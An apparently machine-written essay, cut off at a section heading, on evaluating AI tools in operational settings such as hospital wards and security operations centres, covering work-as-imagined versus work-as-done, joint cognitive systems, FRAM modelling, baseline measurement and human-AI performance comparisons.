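# Evaluating AI Tools in Operational Work as It Is Actually Done

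## The people, the tool and the work: what has to be evaluated

In operational work, people keep a changing process under control, often under time pressure and with incomplete information. These people, generally called operators, include nurses on hospital wards, controllers in control rooms, analysts in security operations centres and dispatchers at emergency desks. Many operators now work with AI tools that flag patients who may deteriorate, rank alarms or propose a next step, and somebody has to decide whether those tools improve the work. Developers usually start with a component test, which scores the tool by itself on stored cases with known answers. They need that score, but it doesn't measure how well people and the tool perform together, called joint performance, because people change what they look at and what they do once the tool is there.

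David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), quotes an early account of a program that lays out an integrated circuit but leaves the last five wires to an experienced designer. The program seems to do well if we count the wires it placed. But the designer did not follow the layout as it grew, does not know why the program put things where it did or why the last five wires would not fit, and has to rethink the whole problem from the beginning. Because the program did most of the steps, the designer lost the understanding that usually comes from doing them. Catching up is harder in medicine, because the patient's condition changes in the meantime.

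### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Whoever chose the steps for that program had some picture of how designers work. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Erik Hollnagel (2017) calls such a picture work-as-imagined, meaning the assumptions, stated or unstated, that people hold about how work should be done. Work-as-done is how people actually do the work, in one case or routinely. Designers, managers and accident investigators rely on work-as-imagined, and so does an evaluator who picks test cases at a desk.

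Hollnagel does not treat this as a fault, since nobody can design a tool or staff a shift without first imagining the work. The trouble comes from planning at a distance. People who plan their own morning soon notice when it goes differently and adjust, but those who plan for others, at another time and place, get little or no such correction. They also have to imagine the conditions of the work, for example that the network is up or the scan is readable. Hollnagel grants that chip production can keep its conditions nearly steady, but thinks most other industries cannot.

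The distinction is much older than these two terms. Hollnagel traces it to the French ergonomists Ombredane and Faverge, who published *L'analyse du travail* in 1955, and field studies of work in France go back further. In *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, Daniellou (2005) describes how Pacaud, a researcher in a laboratory at the French national railway, was studying how to validate psychological tests. She ended up observing railway work in the field, because nobody can check whether a test picks out good workers without knowing what good workers do.

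French-speaking ergonomists went on to contrast the prescribed task with the operator's real activity. De Montmollin (1991), in *Analysis and models of operators activities in complex natural life environments*, claims that no study that tried to model the natural activity found that it conformed to the prescribed task, even among successful operators. This is a sweeping claim, and it rests on what he describes as a catalogue of roughly gathered cases. His warning about method needs less support. Analysts often build a model of the ideal operator from technical documents and end up judging real behaviour by whether it fits the model. An evaluator of an AI tool makes the same mistake if they treat compliance with a protocol as the correct answer.

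Daniellou notes that French ergonomists long contrasted "prescribed work" with "real work", and only much later fully developed the idea that the prescription is itself part of the real work. Operators have to deal with the procedure as well as the process. An AI tool's recommendation is also part of the real work, since an operator who rejects it has still had to read it and may have to justify the rejection in writing.

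Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and human factors specialist, has divided the contrast further. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) defines work-as-disclosed as what people say or write about work. It tends to differ from work-as-done because people do not know the work, cannot easily put it into words, or fear the consequences of being frank. *Work-as-Done and Its Proxies* (Shorrock, 2021) presents a longer list, which includes work-as-prescribed, the version in rules and procedures, as well as work as measured, observed and simulated. An invented example, an alert that warns of deteriorating patients, shows how much these versions can differ.

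| Version of the work | What it consists of | The alert on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Work-as-imagined | What designers, managers or evaluators suppose happens | The design team supposes that a nurse reads each alert as it appears |
| Work-as-prescribed | What rules and procedures lay down | The protocol requires new vital signs within 15 minutes |
| Work-as-disclosed | What people say or write about the work | Nurses tell an interviewer that they nearly always recheck in time |
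| Work-as-done | What operators actually do | Of ten alerts, nurses recheck four in time, glance at three patients from the door, and skip three patients they have just examined |

An evaluator who relies only on the interviews will credit the alert with nearly ten rechecks, when it produced four. Counting protocol violations gives a total of six but doesn't show that three of them were probably sensible. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams recommend the pair of terms because they let people compare what was expected with what happened without first deciding which is right.

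### The joint cognitive system and what it means to keep control

If the picture of the work can be this far off, evaluators need to test more than the tool. In 1983, Hollnagel and Woods proposed the joint cognitive system, which treats as one unit the people and tools that together keep a process under control. Their original definition of a cognitive system, reprinted in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024), required goal-directed behaviour, symbol manipulation, and knowledge of itself and its surroundings that the system could use to plan and change its actions. Their 2005 book dropped the symbol manipulation requirement and defined a cognitive system as one that can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience so as to achieve "anti-entropic ends" (quoted in Bade, 2008, *Cognitive systems*), which means holding order against a drift into disorder. Baxter, in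 *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, puts it more simply, saying that a cognitive system can control what it does. This approach does not depend on whether an AI tool thinks.

*Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) gives the 2005 definition of a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system plus at least one other, or plus an object or a rule that it uses in the work. A nurse with a monitor qualifies, as do two nurses or a whole ward with its protocols, but a nurse alone does not. Baxter adds that the purpose of the system and the focus of the analysis determine where the boundary lies, so evaluators should state where they have drawn it. Suppose an alert saves twelve nurses five minutes each per shift because they now pass doubtful cases to the on-call doctor, who spends ninety extra minutes on them. The tool saves an hour per shift if the boundary includes only the nurses, but adds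 half an hour of work if it also includes the doctor.

Sanderson also explains that evaluators cannot test practitioners, their tools and the demands of the work separately and add up the results, because each shapes the others. The evidence therefore has to come from qualified people who handle authentic problems with representative tools. Even a large study of students working through simplified cases is not a substitute.

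The joint system keeps control through a continuous loop. An operator notices something, interprets it, acts, and forms an expectation of what should happen, which guides where the operator looks next. For example, a nurse expects a patient's blood pressure to settle by four o'clock after surgery. The nurse checks at four, finds it still falling, suspects bleeding, calls the surgeon, and now expects different signs over the next ten minutes. According to Bade, Hollnagel and Woods hold that people search for information and select it, and reject the older model in which people merely respond to the information in front of them.

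Anticipation is the least visible part of the loop and perhaps what most separates experts from novices. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its target with the fewest possible actions, while inexperienced operators made it overshoot and undershoot. Sanderson describes fieldwork in which Xiao watched anaesthesiologists fill syringes in advance and arrange them systematically, which gave them reminders and left them less to do during the busy period. A test that starts when the emergency starts would miss this anticipation.

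A tool can enter the loop at any point, and it then disturbs the neighbouring points. With an alert, for example, what the nurse notices depends less on what she or he expects and more on a threshold that a developer set. In Bade's account, Hollnagel and Woods distinguish two roles for a tool. It can be an amplifier, which extends the operator's own reach into the process, or an interpreter, which stands between the operator and the process, so that the operator knows the process mainly as the tool presents it and may understand it only shallowly. They suspect that more sophisticated tools tend to become interpreters. The distinction does not predict which role a given tool will take, so somebody has to watch people use it to find out.

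### Why a tool does not simply replace a human step

Planners often assume that a tool can take over one step of the work without affecting the rest. Hollnagel and Dekker call this the substitution principle, the idea that a new artefact has only its intended effects. They argue that it holds only where the parts of the work do not interact, which is rarely the case in operational work.

Bainbridge's paper on the "ironies of automation" is the classic account of how automation goes wrong. By irony she meant a solution that enlarges the problem it should solve. In Hollnagel and Dekker's summary, the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave behind the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often with little support. Organisations install the automation because it does the job more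 reliably or cheaply than the operator, then ask the same operator to check that it is working. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that a person needs time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and Bainbridge stressed that physical skills fade without use. The operator therefore takes over rarely, at short notice and out of practice, in the cases the automation could not handle.

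Bainbridge was writing about industrial process control, which leaves open how much carries over to a tool that only gives advice. Woods took up that question two years later with a hypothetical "computer consultant" that asks for data and returns a diagnosis. The person using it has two jobs left, to supply the data and to filter out bad answers. That person is still responsible for the outcome but has little practical authority over it, because the only choices are to accept or reject the machine's answer. Woods expected people in that position either to find reasons to reject everything or, if a wrong override would have too serious consequences for them, to stop overriding the machine at all. He also noted that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's answers.

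Woods drew on mathematical models, by Sorkin, Robinson and himself, that treat the machine and the person as two decision makers in series. In these models the pair can do much better or much worse than the machine alone. Their performance depends mainly on how readily the machine raises an alarm, how busy the person is, and how the person divides their attention.

A simplified calculation (the numbers are invented) shows the size of the effect. Let *s* be the share of deteriorating patients that the tool flags, *a* the share of those correct alerts that nurses act on, and *u* the share of unflagged deteriorating patients whom nurses catch by themselves. The share that nurses and tool catch together is then

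J = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Suppose that 100 patients deteriorate, that nurses without the tool catch 80 of them, and that the tool flags 90. If nurses act on every correct alert and watch everyone else as carefully as before, they catch 90 plus 80% of the remaining 10, which makes 98. (This optimistically assumes that the patients the tool misses are no harder for nurses to spot than the others.) But suppose that many false alarms have taught the nurses to dismiss a fifth of the correct alerts, and that they now assume patients without an alert are safe, so they catch only 3 of the 10 unflagged patients. They then catch 72 plus 3, or 75, which is fewer than they caught without the tool. With the same habits, a tool that flags 95 would raise the total only to 77.5. The component test measures only *s*, so it would not detect the drop from 98 to 75, which comes entirely from *a* and *u*.

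A tool's score can differ from its usefulness, though 75 should not be read as a forecast. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, cites randomised studies in which strong models did not necessarily improve physicians' decisions, and argues that support can change how a clinician approaches a task. For example, someone used to stepwise prompts may keep working step by step, without planning ahead, after the prompts are gone. In an experiment with nurses, predictions helped when they were right and did harm when they misled. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI system that screened for diabetic eye disease and matched specialists under controlled conditions, but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand for reasons the researchers discovered only on site.

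### Adaptation and workarounds

An adaptation is a change in how operators work in response to the tool, the workload or an unexpected event. Although adaptations caused the drop from 98 to 75, most are ordinary, and a tool would often be unusable without them.

Hollnagel and Dekker describe a study by Cook and Woods of anaesthetic teams who received new technology for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass. The teams needed to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, but they could not do this with the system as delivered. So before each procedure, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the pressure sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window on the screen. This is a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the work done when a tool or procedure does not fit. The teams grew so used to the result that they called it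 the "normal" screen. An evaluator who arrived at the first incision would have seen a monitor that worked well and credited the product with the technicians' work.

Operators also adapt to workload. De Montmollin cites a 1972 study in which Spérandio found that air traffic controllers changed their procedures in distinct steps as the number of aircraft rose. If operators switch between several ways of working as their workload changes, a trial on a quiet afternoon tests the tool with only one of those ways.

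Managers adapt as well. In their 2006 book, Woods and Hollnagel state a "law of stretched systems", which Sanderson summarises as people exploiting any improvement to reach a new intensity and tempo of work. If a triage tool cuts each case from ten minutes to six, the desk can handle ten cases an hour instead of six. Somebody will soon expect ten, and the time that used to be available for surprises will be gone. "Law" is a strong word for a regularity that its proponents drew from case studies across industries, and it doesn't quantify the effect. Evaluators can still check, some months after the rollout, whether the expected pace of work has risen.

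Hollnagel (2017) says in a set of slides that people's adjustments make work safe and effective, but are also why things sometimes go wrong. The adjustments are always approximate because resources are limited. Hollnagel and Dekker point to evidence that departing from the rules can be safer than following them in situations the rules never covered. Researchers use the term "graceful extensibility" for a joint system's ability to adapt in this way when events go beyond what it was prepared for. An evaluation that scores every departure from the procedure as an error will penalise this ability.

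### Objections and replies

Nobody sees all of work-as-done. Shorrock (2020), in *Proxies for work-as-done*, concedes that practically every attempt to understand work relies on stand-ins, such as what people imagine or say about it. Direct observation is also imperfect because people may behave differently when watched, and Hollnagel calls work-as-done a moving target because conditions and resources keep shifting. These problems limit what an evaluator can claim, but evaluation is still worthwhile. Stand-ins have different weaknesses, so the evaluator can investigate further where the log, the interview and the observer's notes disagree. The findings remain specific to the workplace studied. De Montmollin thought that methods for studying work carry over in part from one workplace to another, but that the content carries over only with great caution, and the same caution is needed when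 applying a description of one ward's night shift elsewhere.

The distinction can also lead people to romanticize the front line, treating operators as wise and the people who write procedures as fools. Hollnagel and Dekker come fairly close to this. They call human variability an "indispensable asset", and their main cases feature operators who rescued a poor design or were caught out by one, with little about experienced people who drifted into bad habits. De Montmollin, writing in the French tradition, offers a useful corrective. "Operators are not just free artists," he writes, and he allows that Taylor, the founder of scientific management, was not completely wrong, because chemical processes follow their own logic and no industry survives without strong constraints on the task. Hollnagel rejects both forcing practice to match the plan and rewriting the plan to match practice, and wants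 to keep variability "within acceptable limits". That leaves the hard question of who sets the limits. In practice, an evaluator can deal with this by looking at outcomes. A workaround shows that something does not fit, but whether it helps patients or merely saves effort has to be measured separately.

A broader dispute concerns the safety theory that Hollnagel built around these terms. He contrasts "Safety-I", the study of why things go wrong, which aims to restore work-as-imagined, with "Safety-II", the study of why things usually go right. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that Safety-I is a caricature, because safety engineers have long designed hazards out in advance instead of waiting for accidents. She also argues that studying successful work is not enough to prevent losses. Her objection is strong against evaluating a tool only on days when work goes well. It is much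 weaker against the distinction between imagined and actual work, which French ergonomists were using decades before the term Safety-II existed. Leveson's own theory treats accidents as failures of control in a whole system of people, software and organisation, so she and Hollnagel are closer on what to test than they are on safety theory.

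## Describing the work before the tool arrives

Evaluators need to describe and measure work-as-done before the tool arrives, because they cannot go back and observe this baseline once operators have the tool. They need it even if the organisation already has a written procedure, because the procedure lists only the steps that somebody thought to write down, and the tool may have its largest effects on the steps it leaves out.

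### Choosing shifts, sites and people

Hosts usually invite observers on days when someone has time to show them round, so quiet shifts are the easiest to study. But operators may work differently when it is busy, as Spérandio's air traffic controllers did, so a description based only on quiet shifts can be misleading. A small random sample can still miss the busy shifts. If one shift in ten is very busy, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten shifts chosen at random will include no very busy ones. It is better to group the past year's shifts by workload and pick some from each group, including nights, weekends and handovers.

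Averages then need correcting because the sample overrepresents busy shifts. Suppose analysts skip a check on 2% of alerts in ordinary shifts and 12% in busy ones, and busy shifts account for a fifth of all alerts. Weighting each rate by its share of alerts gives the true rate, 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. A plain average of the two rates gives 7%.

Sites differ as much as shifts do. *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis* (van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner, 2026) describes how nine wards in eight Dutch hospitals check a patient's list of medicines before discharge. One ward had no consistent way to do this at weekends. Another had an outdated protocol, so staff passed on the current arrangements by word of mouth. On a third, some nurses kept phoning the pharmacy about deliveries because they did not know they could look up the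 order themselves. An evaluator who had studied only one of these wards would have been wrong about the others. If a tool is going to several sites, the baseline should cover at least two that differ in staffing or computer systems.

The choice of people matters too. In the Dutch study, one contact person reported mostly approaching members of the ward's task forces, knowing these colleagues would be motivated to join. Such volunteers are good at improving a process, but they may know the protocol better than most staff. A baseline also needs newcomers, night staff and the people who receive the work next, such as pharmacy technicians.

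### Watching the work and taking part in it

The simplest way to observe is to sit beside an operator and note what they look at, whom they ask and how long things take. This disturbs the work fairly little, but an experienced operator does a lot that an onlooker cannot see. In participant observation, the researcher does part of the work alongside the operators and runs into the same slow systems and missing permissions. This takes a long time. The researchers in the company study described below stayed for six months, and others stayed 14 months in a university security centre. An untrained researcher also cannot take over a patient or an emergency call, and has to make do with safer, peripheral tasks. Researchers who join in may gradually stop noticing what a stranger would ask about. Working in pairs and comparing notes helps with this.

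People may also behave differently when somebody is watching them. Observers can reduce this effect by staying until the novelty wears off and by promising that notes about individuals won't reach their managers. If the system keeps logs, evaluators can also measure the effect by comparing observed shifts with similar unobserved ones. If nurses recheck 70% of flagged patients in time on observed shifts but only 50% on the others, the baseline is 50%, and evaluators need to read the observer's notes with that gap in mind.

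### Six months in a security operations centre

In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. The 18 participants ranged from analysts to the head of information security. Everyone worked remotely, so the students observed through video meetings, shared screens and text messages. At first, a well-placed insider vouched for the students. They went through the company's onboarding and then did the analysts' tasks, including investigating alerts and collecting data from internal systems.

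This showed them things that documents did not. To deal with a single vulnerability, an analyst searched the central log system, looked up risk scores and fixes elsewhere, consulted an official database, and matched up the results by hand. Formal root-cause reports were rare because staff usually wrote them only for severe or escalated incidents, so anyone learning the work from the archive would have studied mostly unusual cases. The company's security vendor had also released an AI tool for writing log searches, but it could not access important company logs, and in practice it could help only with searches that resembled the examples in the online documentation.

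The students built three tools using language models: one to write log searches, one to draft root cause analyses, and one to find computers that had stopped reporting to the vendor's platform. Their first search tool repeated part of the vendor's mistake. It drew on examples from the vendor's website and only one that the students had written, after investigating an alert about failed logins. The tool wrote worse searches when this example didn't help, and the analysts complained. Analysts also had no proper place to enter an alert's details, so the tool filled in generic or invented values. The students added a separate box for logs and asked the analysts for examples from their own work, which arrived slowly until the centre's director told people to contribute. After that, analysts used the tool more and found it much less disruptive.

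The tool for finding silent computers could save real effort only if it fetched the data itself. The company's AI governance team never approved that, so analysts had to keep supplying the data by hand. A stronger model would not have helped with this. The centre ran a small open model, Mistral 7B, on part of one graphics card. Today's models write far better searches, but they would still lack the company's own examples and permissions.

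The study is good evidence that fieldwork changes what people build, but weak evidence about joint performance. Analysts said that the tools saved time, but Hahn and colleagues ran no controlled comparison, and the same students studied the work, built the tools and collected the feedback. Timing investigations before the tools arrived would have given them something to compare with these reports. They also acknowledge that the findings come from one centre. A new recruit reported starting investigations with the root cause tool to get an approach, which deserves following up elsewhere. A baseline should record how recruits begin an investigation without such help, because later differences in skill may start there.

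### Reconstructing hard cases

Even six months of observation may not include a serious incident. The critical decision method fills this gap with interviews about unusual real events. The interviewer goes over the same incident several times and asks what the person noticed and why they decided as they did. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed the method in 1988 in a project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) presents it as an extension of an older interview method, the critical incident technique.

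*Critical Incident Technique*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes the steps of that older technique. The interviewer first asks the person for the whole story, then builds a timeline of events and of what the person thought at each moment. Next, the interviewer selects the points that matter for the study's purpose and probes each one.

Suppose an analyst cut a payroll server off from the network at 02:40. The timeline shows a first alert at 02:10, a second from a different machine at 02:18, and an unanswered call to the server's owner at 02:25. The interviewer picks 02:18 and asks what made the second alert look related, what else it could have been, and what a newcomer would have done. The analyst explains that both machines share an administrator account, which isn't shown on any screen but which they remember from an earlier incident. A tool given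 only the alerts would lack this fact, and the evaluator could later stage a case to test that specific weakness.

The method depends on memory, and people tend to tell a tidier story once they know how things ended. Evaluators should check the reported times against logs and, where two people handled an incident, interview them separately. They will also learn little about ordinary work from this method, because it selects for unusual events.

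### Collecting records and comparing them with the procedure

Logs and records supply counts and times, but evaluators often need trial and error to learn what to count. Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026), in *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, recorded 28 wound dressings on a German surgical ward to prepare for a robotic assistant. They put a scanner on the dressing trolley to log the materials and pressed keys to time the communication. Their first set of keys recorded who was speaking, which was useless because patient and care provider talked almost constantly. After four rounds of changes, the keys marked requests, waiting and the handover of materials. The recordings showed that many handovers happened without a word, mostly after the assistant had briefly stood waiting beside the care provider. The team compared their results with a published list of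 eight steps for wound care, which omits handovers. A robot built from that list might wait for spoken requests, which care providers seldom make.

Once evaluators have observations, interviews and records, they can compare them with the written procedure step by step. For each difference, they should note what the procedure requires, what people do, how often, why, and whether the outcome suffers. Van Dijk and colleagues made two models for each ward, one from guidelines and protocols and one from interviews with 63 nurses, physicians and pharmacy technicians. The models of daily practice included more activities and people, and the work was less linear. The researchers then asked each team which differences were desirable, and all but one ward proposed at least one improvement.

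However, the pandemic prevented them from checking the interviews by observation, and they concede that they depended on how open and well informed the interviewees were. Their "work-as-done" is therefore closer to work-as-disclosed, and interviews alone make a poor baseline.

### Modelling how one part of the work affects another

A list of differences does not show how a delay in one place causes a shortcut somewhere else. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is meant for that. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, breaks work down into functions, which are things that people, organisations or machines do to produce a result. Each function has up to six aspects:

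- **Input** starts the function, or is what the function transforms.
- **Output** is the result.
- A **Precondition** must hold before the function begins, but does not start it.
- A **Resource** is something the function needs or uses up while it runs.
- **Control** regulates the function, as a procedure or colleagues' expectations do.
- **Time** covers deadlines, durations and the order of events.

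Two functions are coupled when the Output of one serves as a different aspect of the other. The model stops at background functions, which the analyst assumes stay stable throughout the work. *Coming to Grips*, a study of nurses on a neurological and neurosurgical ward, recommends building the model from field notes by coding them for actions and events, grouping the related ones, rewriting them as verbs and then working out the couplings.

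Here is an invented model of alert triage on a night shift, with five functions:

| Function | Who does it | What it depends on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| To run the shift | Shift lead | Background function | Free analysts, escalation rules, 30-minute limit |
| To raise alerts | Detection software | Background function | Alert |
| To gather context | Two analysts | Input: alert. Resource: free analysts. Time: 30-minute limit | Case notes, owner's reply |
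| To decide on escalation | Senior analyst | Input: case notes. Precondition: owner's reply. Control: escalation rules | Escalated case |
| To isolate the machine | Response team | Input: escalated case | Background function, where the model ends |

The next step is to describe how each Output varies. Hollnagel suggests asking whether it comes too early, on time, too late or not at all, and whether it is precise, acceptable or imprecise for whoever needs it next. An acceptable Output requires some adjustment from the next person. If it is imprecise, that person has to check or interpret it, which takes time away from other work. Variations can cancel out, but they can also coincide and reinforce each other, causing a noticeable problem that none of them would have caused alone. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance.

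In the example, eight alerts arrive per hour and each takes an analyst 12 minutes. That makes 96 minutes of work for two analysts, who have 120 minutes between them. One night the log search is slow and adds 4 minutes per alert, so the work grows to 128 minutes and a queue forms. To stay within the 30-minute limit, the analysts write shorter notes and save 3 minutes per alert, which brings the total down to 104. But the senior analyst now finds facts missing in half the cases and phones the analysts, at 5 minutes per call. Four calls add 20 minutes, and the total is 124, again more than they have. Nobody made a mistake, and no component failed. (The minutes come from timing the work. FRAM itself is mainly qualitative, and Hollnagel notes that there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers.)

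### Adding the AI tool to the model

Now suppose the centre plans to introduce a tool that summarises each alert. The evaluator adds a sixth function, "to summarise the alert", and decides where its Output goes. If the summary is a Resource for gathering context, analysts can consult it or ignore it. If it becomes the Input to the escalation decision, it replaces their notes. Real projects involve the same choice. Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) followed early work to fit an AI system for brain scans into a Danish hospital. Those involved explored it as support for triage and for staff attention during scanning, not as a diagnostic authority.

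The new function needs other functions. Someone has to check the summaries, and someone has to keep supplying the tool with local information, as the analysts in the company study did when they contributed their own searches. An out-of-date list of machines may have caused no trouble while analysts knew which entries to distrust, but it can matter a great deal once the tool relies on it.

FRAM treats technology as stable by default, which is a poor assumption for a language model that may answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied FRAM to AI agents that write code inside an AI company, and had to override this assumption. The paper suggests a formal extension of the method, but evaluators don't need to wait for it, because Hollnagel's guide already allows analysts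 to treat technology as variable when they have reason to. The summary in the example would nearly always be on time, but its precision would vary.

If the tool cuts the time per alert from 12 to 7 minutes, the hourly work falls from 96 to 56 minutes. Suppose one summary per hour leaves out an important fact, and correcting it takes 15 minutes. The total is then 71 minutes, which is still less than 96. The model also shows why the owner's reply matters. Analysts with a finished-looking summary have less reason to phone the owner. Suppose that during the baseline they phoned about all 64 alerts on a typical eight-hour night, and the reply reversed the likely decision in 4 cases. If they phone about only half the alerts, and skip calls at random, they will miss 2 of these reversals per night on average.

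FRAM has its own problems. Carlucci and colleagues point out that it requires direct observation, and that their own model, built from public documents, shows work-as-imagined. They also expect different analysts to draw different models from the same material, so it is worth having a second person model part of the work independently. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* cites a warning that the models can become overly complex, and clinicians without training in the method may struggle to read them. van Dijk and colleagues found that the researcher leading a feedback meeting had to explain the method at length.

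### When a swimlane diagram is enough

A swimlane diagram is much easier to read. It has a lane for each person or system, showing their actions in order, with an arrow wherever one action leads to another. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) use these diagrams to find where people and an AI system interact, which is wherever an arrow crosses between their lanes. They ask how each interaction could fail and trace the causes and effects through the diagram.

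Their example is an imaginary AI system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. A December 2023 incident inspired the example. A busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. The imaginary system's recommendation might keep changing. The controller might also be unable to understand it in time, and may then learn to ignore the system or may follow it without understanding.

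In the triage example, an analyst could correct a swimlane diagram on the spot. The diagram would show the notes passing to the senior analyst and, later, the summary passing from the tool to the analysts. It would probably not show that a slow log search leads to shorter notes, because it has no standard place for resources or time limits. Hollnagel warns that a FRAM model with only Inputs and Outputs is just a flow chart, and a swimlane diagram adds little to a flow chart except who does each step. A sensible approach is to draw the swimlanes first, agree with the operators on who does what, and use FRAM only for the part of the work around the tool. The Dutch team coloured the functions in its FRAM models by who performed them, which gives readers some of the benefit of lanes.

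### What the baseline has to deliver

The finished baseline should describe the demands of the work, such as the number of alerts per hour on quiet and busy shifts, the deadlines, and the other tasks that compete for attention. It should list the main sources of uncertainty, which in the example include owners who don't answer and machines that nobody has recorded correctly. It should also describe the informal practices that safety depends on, with evidence that it does. Remembering which machines share an account may be one such practice, and evaluators can check by counting how often that knowledge changes a decision. A practice that never changes a decision may be only a habit, though it could still matter in a rare emergency.

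The baseline measurements need definitions that will still work after the rollout. "Minutes to gather context", for example, needs a start and an end that the new software will also record. Finally, the evaluators should write down what they expect the tool to change, and date the document, so that nobody can later present a surprise as the plan. Operators can help with this. University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* suggests interviews or simulations with the people affected, though not as the only method, and gives the example of an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care, where this might reveal a need for training against over-reliance. For the triage tool, the predictions could look like this:

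| Measure | Baseline | Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to gather context, per alert | 12 | 7 | 10 or more |
| Calls to owners, per night | 64 | About 32 | More than 55 |
| Decisions reversed by an owner's reply, per night | 4 | 2 | No fall over 30 nights |

The last row needs many nights of data. If reversals occur independently, the nightly count varies by roughly the square root of its average, so when the average is 4, a count of 2 will often occur by chance. Over 30 nights the baseline would be about 120, give or take 11, and a fall to 60 would be unmistakable. But the fall could mean either that analysts are missing errors or that the tool has helped them decide correctly at first. To find out which, somebody has to phone the owners in a sample of the cases where the analysts did not.

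## Choosing comparisons and measures

A dated prediction such as "7 minutes per alert" is nearly a testable question. Vendors and managers usually make vaguer claims. "Saves time", for example, doesn't specify whose time, on which cases, or what may get worse in exchange. For the alert-summarising tool in the triage example, a testable version might be: do the analysts and the senior analyst together spend at least 2 minutes less per alert with the summaries than without them, without missing more real attacks? The time would run from the alert's arrival to the escalation decision, and both conditions would have to hold on ordinary nights and on busy ones.

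The measured saving depends heavily on when timing starts and stops. If only the gathering of context is timed, the summaries save 5 minutes per alert. If the timing also includes the 15 minutes an hour that analysts spend correcting a bad summary, eight alerts take 71 minutes instead of 96, and the saving falls to about 3 minutes per alert. Whoever pays for the tool should set the minimum worthwhile saving before seeing any results.

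A test of whether a tool catches more deteriorating patients also needs a limit on false alarms, because a tool that flags every patient would catch them all. Evaluators should also name one main measure in advance. With ten independent measures and the usual 5% threshold for significance, a tool that changes nothing has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing to change at least one of them.

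### Three comparisons

Evaluators need to know how people perform alone, how the tool performs alone, and how the two perform together, all on comparable cases. "People alone" means people working with their current colleagues and equipment, so it is the baseline. "Tool alone" means the results if someone carried out every output without judging it, even if nobody plans to work that way.

Comparing people using the tool with people working alone shows whether the tool improves on present work. Comparing people using the tool with the tool alone shows whether human judgement adds anything to the output. Comparing people alone with the tool alone shows which performs better and, case by case, where each goes wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for cases where people and AI together outperform people alone, and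 reserves "synergy" for cases where they outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

They illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI system for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | Tool alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

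The hotel tool produced the larger gain over people working alone, 14 percentage points against 9, but people using it did worse than the tool would have done by itself. A comparison only with people working alone would miss this. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the tool.

### What the experiments have found

The 2024 review pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, expressing each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The pairs beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* =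 −0.54). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as they do in much of triage and alarm handling.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Pairs of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), so the pattern has held despite a large change in the technology. But the second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone.

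These averages are poor forecasts for any particular ward or control room because results varied enormously between experiments. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, possibly because small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is the clearest practical hint from the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as something to test, since experiments that divided the task may have differed in other ways too.

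Short experiments may also underestimate what human–AI pairs can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most experimenters had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with synergy when participants got this feedback and with losses when they did not. This compares different studies, so it is only suggestive. An evaluator should still check whether the trial gives operators as much feedback as the job does. The amount varies by job, since a dispatcher may learn the outcome of a call within the hour but a triage nurse may never learn what happened to a patient.

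### When the tool outperforms people

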